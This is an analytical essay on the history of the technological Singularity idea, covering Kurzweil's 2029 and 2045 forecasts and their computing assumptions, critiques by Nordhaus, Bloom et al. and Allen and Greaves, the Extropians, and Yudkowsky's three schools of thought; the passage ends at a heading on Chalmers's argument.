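The share of consumer spending that goes to computing matters because overall growth is an average weighted by spending. Suppose productivity grows by 10 percent a year in computing and 1 percent elsewhere. If computing accounts for a tenth of spending, overall growth is 1.9 percent. If its share rises to half, growth is 5.5 percent. But if people spend a smaller share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, overall growth falls back toward 1 percent however fast computers improve, because slow sectors such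 as housing and nursing care come to dominate the economy.

If companies can easily enough replace other inputs with computers, capital earns a rising share of income and growth accelerates. If they can't, scarce workers and materials hold production back. Nordhaus compared these predictions with American data. Most of his tests for an approaching singularity failed, and he concluded that it was not near. Capital's share of income had been rising, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away.

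Kurzweil has argued that official statistics miss much of the improvement in computers because they count $1,000 of computing as $1,000 whatever the machine can do. This is a reasonable complaint about measured productivity, but it applies less to Nordhaus's tests, which use shares of spending and income measured in dollars. Nordhaus's data are good evidence that half a century of fast computers hadn't set off an economic explosion. Because they end before the recent spread of AI, they are much weaker evidence about machines that can do most of a person's job.

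### Falling research productivity

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested the feedback in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing how fast something improved with how much research went into improving it. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. They also found falling research productivity in crops and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, it had dropped by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or by half about every 13 years.

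In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the resources devoted to it. If research effort is the measure of those resources, an 18-fold increase should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks, but it stayed at about two years. Better tools must have helped the chip designers, but the remaining problems got harder at least as fast as the tools improved.

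François Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued along these lines in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He later added a note pointing to a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who had taken part in Hanson's debate on Vinge. They asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades and found little sign that the later ones were more important, although science had grown enormously. Sandberg mentions an older version of the idea, Rescher's law, which says that the number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of the investment, so exponentially growing budgets produce linear progress.

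Computers kept improving exponentially because companies kept hiring more researchers, so these results don't show that progress has to slow down. Kurzweil's third premise also includes growing resources. But he attributes the acceleration to technology building on itself, whereas chips needed a rapidly growing human effort just to keep improving at a constant rate, and the number of researchers can't keep multiplying forever.

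Machines that do research could remove that limit. Sandberg describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, in which computers join the community of computer scientists once they are nearly as capable as people. The larger this community, the faster the price of computing falls, and the more machines a given budget adds. If the price at first halves every four years, the community becomes infinite after 4.6 years with a large budget and after 21.5 years with a hundredth of it. Solomonoff assumed that research does not get harder as it advances, but Bloom and his colleagues later found that it does.

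Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson combined the two ideas in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which considers what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the hardware stayed the same. Progress would speed up if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency, and slow down if efficiency less than doubled. Based on past improvements in AI software, they thought acceleration was more likely than not, but the estimates are rough, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent it.

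*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text on a University of Southern California website, describes the law as a trend that Kurzweil takes as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. Eth and Davidson's argument depends on a number that researchers can measure separately for each field, rather than on a general law. That number may be high enough for software but too low for chips, crops or medicine.

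## The Singularity Is Near: merger with machines and the date 2045

Kurzweil took up the word "singularity" in 2001. In *The Singularity* (2001), a text for the website Edge, he predicted that the event would occur just before the middle of the century. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) narrows this to 2045 and gives the word a meaning quite different from Vinge's.

### A period that people pass through

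Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and affects people so deeply that it permanently transforms human life. For Vinge it was the arrival of the first superhuman mind. Kurzweil distinguished the two most clearly in *A singularity q + a* (2005). He predicted that machines would match human intelligence within a quarter century and then far surpass it, but he called this "just the precursor". The Singularity would come later, when machines redesigned themselves so quickly that unenhanced people could no longer follow. Vinge's event would therefore precede Kurzweil's, perhaps by fifteen years.

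The word "unenhanced" matters because Kurzweil thought history would seem to break only for people who had not merged their minds with machines. People who had merged would keep up because they would be getting more intelligent themselves. Vinge doubted that anyone who became superhuman would still be the same person in any useful sense. Kurzweil expected civilization to stay human because he defined human beings as the species that tries to go beyond its limits. That definition would cover almost any ambitious successor, including Moravec's robots, so it is little reassurance to anyone worried about being replaced.

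In the first chapter, Kurzweil places the book in a tradition that starts with von Neumann's remark to Ulam. He found two ideas in the remark, exponential progress and a singularity, though Ulam had mentioned acceleration without saying it was exponential. Next come Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's column and novel, Kurzweil's own first book, Moravec's *Mind Children*, and Vinge's 1993 paper, and finally Moravec's *Robot*, Broderick's *The Spike* and the writings of the futurist John Smart. Moravec and Broderick also checked parts of the manuscript.

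This history makes the tradition look more united than it was. Kurzweil quoted Good's argument but stopped just before the condition that the machine be docile. He also wrote that his first book had shown machines greatly exceeding human intelligence by 2050, but that book's chronology allowed until 2070 for a machine to pass the Turing test.

### Six epochs

Kurzweil placed the merger in a history of the universe that he divided into six epochs, each with its own way of storing information.

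| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neural activity |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere |

Each epoch uses the methods of the one before to create something new. DNA guided the growth of brains, and brains, with the help of hands, produced technology. The Singularity begins in the fifth epoch, when technology masters the methods of biology. In the sixth, intelligence reorganizes nearby matter into computers and spreads from the Earth at the speed of light, or faster if physicists find a way around that limit.

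Kurzweil's first four epochs describe history, while the last two are forecasts. The earlier steps don't closely resemble a merger. When brains evolved, most living things went on without them, as bacteria still do. The new carrier of information appeared beside the old ones without absorbing them. This pattern therefore fits Moravec's separate machine successors at least as well as it fits Kurzweil's fifth epoch.

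### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Three overlapping technologies were supposed to bring about the merger, and Kurzweil gave each a different job.

Kurzweil thought genetics would keep people alive long enough to see the Singularity. He expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when doctors would overcome most major diseases and greatly slow aging. One of his examples was a gene that makes fat cells store energy. When researchers blocked it in mice, the animals ate a lot, stayed thin and lived about 20 percent longer.

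Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s. It would rebuild the body and connect the brain to computers, mainly through nanobots, robots the size of blood cells. Some would replace red blood cells and carry oxygen so efficiently that a person could sit at the bottom of a pool for four hours without breathing. Billions of others would enter the brain's capillaries to record its structure, create virtual reality by replacing signals from the senses, and add machine intelligence to the brain's own.

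Kurzweil used "robotics" to mean strong AI, or machines with intelligence at or above the human level. He expected that from about the end of the 2020s it would supply the intelligence that people merge with.

Vinge's singularity needs only the last of these. Kurzweil's also needs nanotechnology, because without a close connection between machines and the brain, rapidly improving machines would leave people behind, as they do in Moravec's account. Kurzweil acknowledged dangers in all three technologies, such as a terrorist's engineered virus, but thought a ban would drive research underground and leave responsible scientists without the tools to develop defenses.

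The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a ball-shaped form of carbon, objected to the idea of machines that build things atom by atom. He argued that a machine's fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too thick to work in the tiny space where a chemical reaction happens. The atoms they carried would also tend to stick to them. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous, answered that his designs had no such fingers and pointed to the ribosome, a structure in every living cell that assembles proteins from molecular parts. Smalley replied that such biological machinery works in water and cannot make most of the materials engineers use. Kurzweil sided with Drexler. The ribosome proves that molecular machines can assemble some things, but Kurzweil needed machines that could make almost anything.

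Kurzweil also described a debate in which a Nobel laureate said that nobody would see self-replicating nanomachines for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a century at the current pace, but used the law of accelerating returns to estimate that it would take only 25 calendar years. If the laureate had already allowed for faster progress, this estimate counts the acceleration twice. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered Kurzweil a humane idealist, but thought nanobots and the copying of minds were less likely than Kurzweil supposed, even within a century.

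### The computing power of a brain, revised

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines by 2029 starts with an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1999 he had estimated it at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (cps), assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections, and 200 calculations per second at each connection.

In 2005 he used Moravec's method and asked how much computing engineers needed to reproduce what a part of the brain does. He had three examples:

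- **The retina.** Moravec's 10^9 instructions per second, multiplied by 75,000 because the brain is that many times as heavy as the nerve tissue involved, gives about 10^14.
- **Hearing.** Lloyd Watts, who modeled the auditory system, needed 10^11 cps to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions responsible contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain needs at most about 10^14.
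- **The cerebellum**, which helps to control movement. A simulation of 10,000 of its neurons took 10^8 cps, or 10,000 for each neuron. For 10^11 neurons this comes to 10^15.

Kurzweil raised the result to 10^16 to be cautious. He sensibly counted only the fifth of the retina's thickness that processes images but, like Moravec, underestimated its area. Correcting the area lowers the first estimate to roughly 10^13.

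The agreement among the three estimates is also less impressive than it looks, because all are based on sensing and movement, the functions scientists understood best. None shows how much computing the brain's reasoning areas would need.

Copying a particular person would take more detail. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* multiplies 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals per second and 1,000 calculations per signal to get 10^19 calculations per second.

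Some estimates based on how neurons work are higher still. Dettmers (2015), a machine learning researcher, compared the chemical and electrical processes in a neuron with a convolutional net, a type of neural network often used on images. He found them very similar, which means that one neuron does the work of a whole network. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^21 operations per second and concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century. But under Kurzweil's price formula, that much computing power would cost $1,000 in about 2037, only fourteen years after 10^16 operations per second would. Dettmers's conclusion therefore depends mostly on his doubts about future hardware.

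### How Kurzweil reached 2029

Kurzweil gave several dates for when $1,000 would buy 10^16 cps. His chart shows 2025, and the formula in the appendix gives 2023. In the text he preferred 2020, because specialized chips or idle computers on the Internet could make computing a hundred or a thousand times cheaper. The differences hardly affect his forecast, since he expected the software to take about ten years longer than the hardware.

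Kurzweil expected the software to come from the brain. Scientists would scan it in ever finer detail, build working models of its regions, and learn the principles each region works on. Engineers would then use those principles in machines. He predicted good models of every region by the mid-2020s and a computer that could pass the Turing test by 2029. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he again gave 2029 as the date when this work would be complete.

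So the date depends on the speed of brain science, for which Kurzweil had no curve like the one for computer prices. He wrote that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and that researchers had already modeled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. If the number of modeled regions had also doubled every year, researchers would have modeled them all in about four years. He more sensibly allowed two decades, but he didn't calculate that figure from any trend. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) makes a similar criticism, that Kurzweil argued software would develop quickly but didn't measure its progress in years or compare it with progress in hardware.

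### How Kurzweil reached 2045

The later date comes from a calculation about all the world's computers. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI, reconstructed it from the third chapter. With the multiplication filled in, the steps are:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 cps.
2. The world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
3. The machines produced in one year will therefore provide 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 cps.
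4. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 cps each also provide 10^26 cps, so a year's new machines will equal all of humanity.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps.
6. A year's new machines will then provide 10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 cps, a billion times as much as all human brains.

The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are inconsistent with the rest of the book. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Kurzweil wrote that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand brains by 2030, which is 10^19 cps, a hundred times the figure in the first step. To get from 10^17 in about 2032 to 10^26 in 2045, the computing power that $1,000 buys would have to double every five months. Under the appendix's formula, it doubles about every nine months around 2040 and reaches 10^26 only in 2049.

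| Assumption about prices | What $1,000 buys in 2045 | A year's new machines compared with all human brains |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's third chapter | 10^26 cps | 1 billion times |
| The appendix's formula | 2.4 × 10^24 cps | 24 million times |
| Growth stays at the formula's rate for 2000 | 4.3 × 10^20 cps | 4,300 times |

All three rows assume that the world spends $1 trillion a year. A tenfold error in spending would move the formula's date by only a little over two years. Physics doesn't rule out such numbers. Kurzweil estimated that a kilogram of well-organized matter could perform 10^42 calculations per second without producing much heat.

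A bigger weakness is the choice of a billion as the threshold. AI Impacts saw no reason why matching all human brains in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. Kurzweil wrote in the book that this would not yet be a profound expansion of human intelligence, but didn't explain how much would be enough. His formula gives 2034 for a thousandfold threshold, 2042 for a millionfold threshold and 2049 for a billionfold one. The publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel keeps the 2045 date but mentions only a millionfold gain.

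AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil compared one year's production of computers with the whole stock of human brains. This matters less because, if production doubles every year, the machines from all earlier years add up to about the current year's production, so the error is at most a factor of two.

The calculation also measures only computing power. A billion times as many calculations might support a very large population of humanlike minds without making any of them a billion times as intelligent. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, Kurzweil said that humans would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The calculation doesn't show that this merger will happen, because the merger also depends on the nanobots working.

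The sixteen-year gap between 2029 and 2045 is also puzzling. Kurzweil agreed with Good that machines at the human level would redesign themselves in an ever faster cycle. He imagined scientists a million times as intelligent and as fast as today's, who would make a century of progress in an hour. One might expect such a cycle to start soon after 2029 and push progress far above the old trend. Yet he reached 2045 by extending a curve that human engineers had produced. He argued that people would eventually be too slow to keep the acceleration going, and that machines would then take over and continue the trend. But he gave no reason why an intelligence explosion should keep progress so close to the curve.

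### Seeing past the horizon

Kurzweil accepted Vinge's comparison with a black hole but thought people could still reason about life after the Singularity, just as physicists can say a good deal about the inside of a black hole without entering one. Hanson had replied to Vinge in a similar way in 1998, arguing that creatures capable of abstract thought should be able to understand higher minds in a general way. But physicists have a precise theory of gravity that they have tested outside black holes, while nobody has a comparable theory of superhuman minds.

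The dialogue *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* describes one version of the Singularity as a moving horizon, much like the one Lorrey described in the 1998 debate. A moving horizon suits Kurzweil's gradual merger better than a barrier at a fixed date would.

Kurzweil was also confident because he expected the new intelligence to grow out of human civilization and so continue it. From this he inferred that machines would respect people who chose to stay biological. He tested the idea in imaginary conversations among himself, a woman named Molly from 2004, and a machine named George from 2048. George promises reverence, and Molly worries that she will be a revered pet. When Kurzweil compares her position to the preservation of the rain forest, she replies that people have not done very well at that. He then argues that all life on Earth uses less than a millionth of the solar system's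 matter and energy, so preserving it would take almost none of the resources available to the machines. That is a good reason to think the machines could keep people, but it doesn't show that they would want to.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the plan to learn from the brain. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* notes that their article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, came out in *MIT Technology Review* shortly before the Singularity Summit in New York. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought the software for human-level AI might come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They did not expect any of these to succeed by 2045.

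Allen and Greaves's main argument was what they called the complexity brake. The economist Arnold Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their claim that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The brain is especially difficult because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular task, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) highlighted their point that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find. Progress in brain science would therefore not accelerate as scanners improved. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces extracts in which Allen and Greaves granted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought that Kurzweil's dates required "a massive acceleration" in the understanding of the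 brain.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's circuits cannot each have a separate design, because the genome has no room for so many. Its three billion letters carry about 800 million bytes. He thought compression would reduce this to around 50 million, of which half might concern the brain. The brain has about 10^14 connections, so the same simple plans must repeat many times, as they clearly do in the cerebellum.

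Kurzweil estimated that the genome could be compressed to about 50 million bytes. Ordinary compression programs shrink it only a little, but his figure is still reasonable because geneticists think natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of the genome, or about 80 million bytes. He was therefore right that the brain's initial design is compact. The rest of the brain's complexity comes from experience, and a machine could acquire it by learning.

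But a compact design can still be very hard to understand. The genome affects the brain through a long series of interactions among proteins and cells, and nobody can read the brain's wiring directly from its letters. Even a complete wiring diagram may not be enough to understand a brain. Biologists published one in 1986 for *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons, and decades later they still could not fully predict the worm's behavior from it. This is strong evidence for Allen and Greaves's view that scanning and understanding progress at different speeds.

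Kurzweil's favorite answer to pessimists was the Human Genome Project. In 1990, he recalled, biochemists had spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome and thought the whole would take a century or more. Doubling that fraction thirteen or fourteen times is enough to cover the whole genome, and the project finished on time. But the project involved reading letters that were all about equally easy to read. Learning what the letters do has taken much longer, and understanding the brain is more like that task.

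*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) gives Allen a different reply. It argues that scanning lets people model a system without understanding it, so engineers could simulate a brain first and study it afterward. This avoids Allen's complexity brake, but it rules out Kurzweil's lower estimate of 10^16 cps, which is enough only if engineers know which details of the brain they can leave out. Without that knowledge, they have to copy everything that might matter, which takes at least 10^19 cps and much better scans.

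### A route that bypassed the brain

Engineers built the most capable AI systems of the 2020s by training large neural nets to predict enormous amounts of text, images and computer code, not by scanning brains. These nets are loosely based on a 1940s model of the neuron, but designing them did not require working models of the brain's several hundred regions.

In 1999 Kurzweil had suggested training a new system on the world's books as an alternative to copying the brain. In 2005 he described how one of his companies had trained a computer on thousands of hours of recorded speech, and how the skill could then be copied to any other computer in seconds. But he considered the brain the most promising source of software, and he based his schedule for the 2020s on it.

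Training on data therefore weakens both sides of the argument with Allen and Greaves. Their complexity brake may well slow brain science, but it did not prevent rapid progress in AI, because engineers can train a network without understanding in detail how it works. Kurzweil's explanation of how machines would reach human level by 2029 fails even if they do reach it by then. The growth of computing power, which was also part of his argument, did help, but his estimate of the brain's computing power, like Moravec's, leaves out the computing needed for training.

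The change also affects what he expected after 2029. He had argued that machine intelligence would remain human partly because engineers would derive it from the design of the brain. Networks trained on human writing are also linked to humanity, but through what people have written rather than the structure of their brains. Their success does not bring the merger closer, because engineers would still need the detailed knowledge of the brain that AI developers managed without to join a machine to a person's thoughts or copy a mind.

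## How the idea spread and divided into three meanings

By the time *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, people had been arguing about the Singularity on the Internet for more than a decade. The groups that took up the idea wanted such different things from it that the word soon had several meanings.

### The Extropians

The Extropians gave the idea its first regular audience outside science fiction. Their name comes from "extropy", their word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for growth. Max More began publishing the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the institute to 1990, though More gave 1992 in a notice to prospective members. The Extropian mailing list started in 1991.

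Members and donors paid for the Extropy Institute. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) lists prices of $30 a year for an ordinary membership and $250 for a corporate one. In *Extropy Institute needs you!* (More, 1999), More reported almost 1,000 free electronic members but fewer paying members than three years before, probably because anyone could join the mailing list for free. The institute closed in 2006. According to Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes*, the institute's founders then took up the "proactionary principle", which holds that people should go ahead with new technologies and solve problems as they arise.

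The Extropians wanted to overcome every natural limit on human life, including death, and many also wanted to do without most of government. The Observer (1995) described a mixture of Ayn Rand's and Friedrich Hayek's free-market ideas, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and a special handshake. The Singularity appealed to them as an enormous increase in what an individual could do. But Finney (1996) reminded others on their mailing list that in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* it consisted largely of people joining a group mind, which did not suit their individualism. The Extropians' FAQ gave the word another meaning, the time when technology develops fastest. Sandberg mentions this definition on the *Transhuman Page* and admits that no clear one exists.

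### Yudkowsky's halving intervals

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he joined the argument in late 1996, and he wanted to bring the Singularity about. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to the mailing list, he announced a web page titled "Staring into the Singularity". He meant it to convince readers that they could not comprehend beings smarter than humans, and that discussing life after the Singularity was therefore futile. He also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

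The best-known part of the essay gives the reasoning behind the four-year hyperbolic model that Hanson criticized again in 1998. Human engineers take two years to double computing speed. If computers of human ability do the work instead, each doubling should take two years of their own thinking time. A computer that runs twice as fast gets through those two years in one, so the intervals keep halving. In a later version of the essay, quoted in Papworth's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), Yudkowsky used current computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to arrive at the year 2021.

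Hanson (1996) had made two short objections to an earlier statement of the argument: computing power is not the same as intelligence, and Yudkowsky had not shown that a doubling takes two subjective years. The second is more damaging because engineers also have to build factories and test chips, and faster thinking does little to speed up either. If such work takes even one month of each doubling, the intervals never fall below a month and computing power never becomes infinite.

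Finney noticed that the result also depends on whose time is measured. If minds only run faster, progress speeds up by the calendar but not as the minds experience it. In Yudkowsky's model, every doubling feels like two years to the computers that achieve it, so they experience infinitely many years of ordinary exponential growth. Only an outside observer sees a singularity after four years.

In another message, Yudkowsky (1996) went beyond speed and proposed an event he called a "Perceptual Transcend", after which everything a mind could previously invent becomes obvious to it. Such a mind would take in all human knowledge at once, as people take in a picture. He was trying to get from Vinge's weak superhumanity to the strong kind. With enough computing power, a mind might immediately perceive what it once had to work out, leaving it free to build new thoughts on top. He admitted that he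 had invented the concept in about thirty seconds, and that nobody knew whether a really new kind of thought would result.

In the same message he argued that superhuman minds, or Powers, would be ethical. He reasoned that a very intelligent mind would question all its goals and look for one that justified itself, and that such a goal would be right for every other mind too. His argument assumes that a self-justifying goal exists and that the mind would give up its built-in goals for it. It also conflicts with his advice not to discuss life after the Singularity, because it predicts the most important thing about that life, whether the Powers will be kind.

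Yudkowsky also wanted recruits, and proposed a pamphlet titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". He expected the Singularity to spread faster than Extropian culture because it was a smaller idea and easier to remember. Finney replied that people on the list already meant different things by it. Some meant a literally infinite rate of progress, and others meant a horizon beyond which earlier people could not understand what came later. He thought the world was already in the middle of a singularity in the second sense, because people from a few thousand years ago would find most modern activities incomprehensible.

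### A book, a warning and a website

Damien Broderick took the idea to a wider public in *The Spike*, which Broderick (2012) describes as the first book-length treatment of the technological Singularity. The title refers to a graph of progress that climbs almost straight up. A Melbourne publisher released the book in 1997, and the SF Encyclopedia gives its subtitle as *Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*. Americans had trouble buying it, and Yudkowsky was still looking for a way to get copies for half a dozen people when he wrote *Review of "The Spike"* (Yudkowsky, 1997). He called *The Spike* a fine book and "Wrong, of course", adding that a book about the future could at best be wrong but interesting.

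Broderick found the steep curve in much older science fiction magazines. In February 1952, Robert Heinlein published a graph in *Galaxy* with four possible continuations of what he called the curve of human achievement, and he expected the steepest. G. Harry Stine wrote about the curve in *Analog* in 1961. Popular readers had therefore seen the claim that technology in general was accelerating three decades before Vinge's *Omni* column.

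Bill Joy reached far more people by attacking the prospect in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," the cover story of *Wired* in April 2000. Joy had met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998, read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before its publication, and then read Moravec's *Robot*. He accepted their forecasts of computing power and thought that by 2030 engineers would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Moravec welcomed robots as humanity's heirs, but Joy feared that they would replace it, and he quoted Moravec's remark that biological species almost never survive a meeting with superior competitors.

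Joy's main argument was about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, the three technologies on which Kurzweil later based his merger of humans and machines. Joy warned that their products might copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread without limit. The technologies also needed no rare materials or huge factories, so a small group with the right knowledge might cause the kind of destruction that had once required a state. Joy therefore recommended "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

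Kurzweil rejected relinquishment but defended Joy against a critic who thought self-replicating machines were at least a hundred years away. He wrote that organizers often invited him as the optimist and Joy as the pessimist. Joy, Moravec and Kurzweil expected similar hardware at about the same time. They disagreed about whether to look forward to it mainly because they had different expectations of what would happen to people who remained biological.

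Kurzweil replied to Joy in a summary of *The Singularity Is Near* that he published on KurzweilAI.net four years before the book came out. He started the website in early 2001, ran it through his own company, and used it to prepare readers for the book and to collect related work, such as *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001). Within days or weeks of the summary's publication, Molloy (2001) copied all of it to the Extropians' mailing list in case it vanished from the Internet. In the summary, Kurzweil recalls that in the 1980s he found it difficult to look beyond the "event horizon" of superhuman machines, and says that twenty years of thinking about them changed his mind.

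### Institutes, summits and a university

Meanwhile, Yudkowsky had begun to organize. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity, partly by starting an AI industry. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he asked the mailing list how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had found their first volunteers and money. He also wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) for people who expected superhuman intelligence and wanted to work for it.

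Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, Internet entrepreneurs who provided the early money. At first they wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, but Yudkowsky soon stopped believing that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be good. By 2005 the institute's main goal had become a theory of "Friendly" AI and software based on it. An online encyclopedia article, *Yudkowsky* (2005), explains that the outcome of the singularity would depend heavily on the structure of the first AI to exceed human intelligence. If superhuman minds were utterly incomprehensible, as Yudkowsky had claimed in 1996, people could design a friendly one only by luck, so the new goal assumes that they can foresee something about such minds.

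The institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped pay for the event and became the institute's most important donor. Kurzweil spoke, and so did critics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The Summits continued until 2012 and brought the institute the donors and researchers it wanted. The institute then passed the conference to Singularity University and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

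Singularity University has more to do with business than with superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil founded it in 2008 with Peter Diamandis, the creator of the X Prize for private spaceflight. It rented space at a NASA research center in California. Google was an early sponsor, and participants paid fees. It has never been an accredited university. Its teachers encouraged entrepreneurs and executives to use rapidly improving technologies to address problems such as hunger and disease, or to start companies. Vinge lectured there on group minds in 2012, but most of what it taught would be just as useful if no machine ever exceeded human intelligence.

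### Three claims under one name

In September 2007 Yudkowsky (2007) sorted this confusion into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart |
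| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything after such minds appear | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve intelligence can use the gain to improve it further | The process runs away at the speed of electronics and stops only near physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending Moore's law past the first superhuman machine to describe the year 2099, as Kurzweil had done, contradicts both other schools. If the event horizon is absolute, no one can describe that year. If machines take over research and work at electronic speed, progress will outpace Moore's law long before then.

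Extending a smooth curve conflicts with the event horizon only once superhuman minds appear. Until then, the curve can be used to predict when they will arrive without predicting what they will do, as Vinge did with Moravec's hardware trend. The claim that machines will quickly reach the limits of physics also conflicts with the event horizon, because it is a prediction about what happens beyond it.

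Yudkowsky compared the strong form of the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Let k be that average number. If k is below 1, a single improvement leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

improvements, counting itself. That is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. At k = 1 or more, the series never ends.

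A value above 1 keeps the process going but does not make it fast. If k is 1.1 and each round takes a year, the yearly number of improvements grows by only 10 percent a year, which is too slow to call an explosion. The strong claim therefore also needs short rounds, which Yudkowsky expected because transistors are faster than neurons. Hanson's objection about subjective years applies here too. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* clarifies the timing by separating improvement in software alone, in software and chip technology, and in everything including chip production. Developers can test new software as soon as they have trained a new model, but more chip production requires new factories. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky still treated the returns from reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

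Writers often combined ideas from more than one school, so the schools are easier to separate than the people in them. Vinge used Good's intelligence explosion to explain why superhuman minds would arrive so abruptly. Kurzweil's 2001 summary includes a nearly vertical growth curve, an event horizon and scientists who keep making themselves more intelligent, all within a few paragraphs. Yudkowsky complained about writers who mix the three into "Singularity paste", but he had done it himself in "Staring into the Singularity", where he took his date from Moore's law, described a runaway process and concluded that the result was incomprehensible. A *Singularitarian FAQ* from the same circle also moves directly from halving intervals to a horizon beyond which everything changes.

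He was more critical of the Extropian definition of the singularity as the period of fastest technological development. He wrote that this definition might be correct, but that no consequences follow from it.

### Where the three come apart

Any one of the three can be true without the others.

| Case | Accelerating change | Event horizon | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology improves exponentially for a century, and no mind exceeds the human level | Yes | No | No |
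| One superhuman machine appears after decades of slow progress | No | Yes | Only if it can design a better machine |
| People enhance their own minds a little every year | Possibly | Only for people who stay as they are | Possibly, but slowly |

In the first case, the world of 2100 would be far richer than today's, and forecasters could still use their curves to predict when inventions would arrive. Vinge would not call this a Singularity, however rapid the progress.

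The second case would confirm Vinge's view, and anyone who relied on trends would have failed to predict it. For example, researchers might find the right design through a lucky experiment after thirty disappointing years. The machine would understand much that they don't, so their forecasts would immediately become unreliable. But it may be unable to improve on its design, in which case there would be no intelligence explosion. If it can improve itself, accelerating change might begin only after its arrival.

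Gradual enhancement is the hardest case to classify. Lorrey argued in the 1998 debate that people would see about as far ahead each year as they had the year before, so the horizon would keep moving. After a century they may be as far above present-day humans as any machine, though none of them would remember crossing a line. People who refused enhancement would find their enhanced neighbors increasingly hard to understand. Yudkowsky used this route to illustrate his own school, since people with brain-computer interfaces would probably design better ones. But each new device would need months or years of testing on living brains, so this feedback could occur without ever becoming explosive.

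Evidence for one meaning is therefore often irrelevant to another. For example, cheaper computers are evidence of accelerating change, but they have very little bearing on whether a machine can improve its own design and none on whether people could foresee its decisions.

### Chalmers's argument

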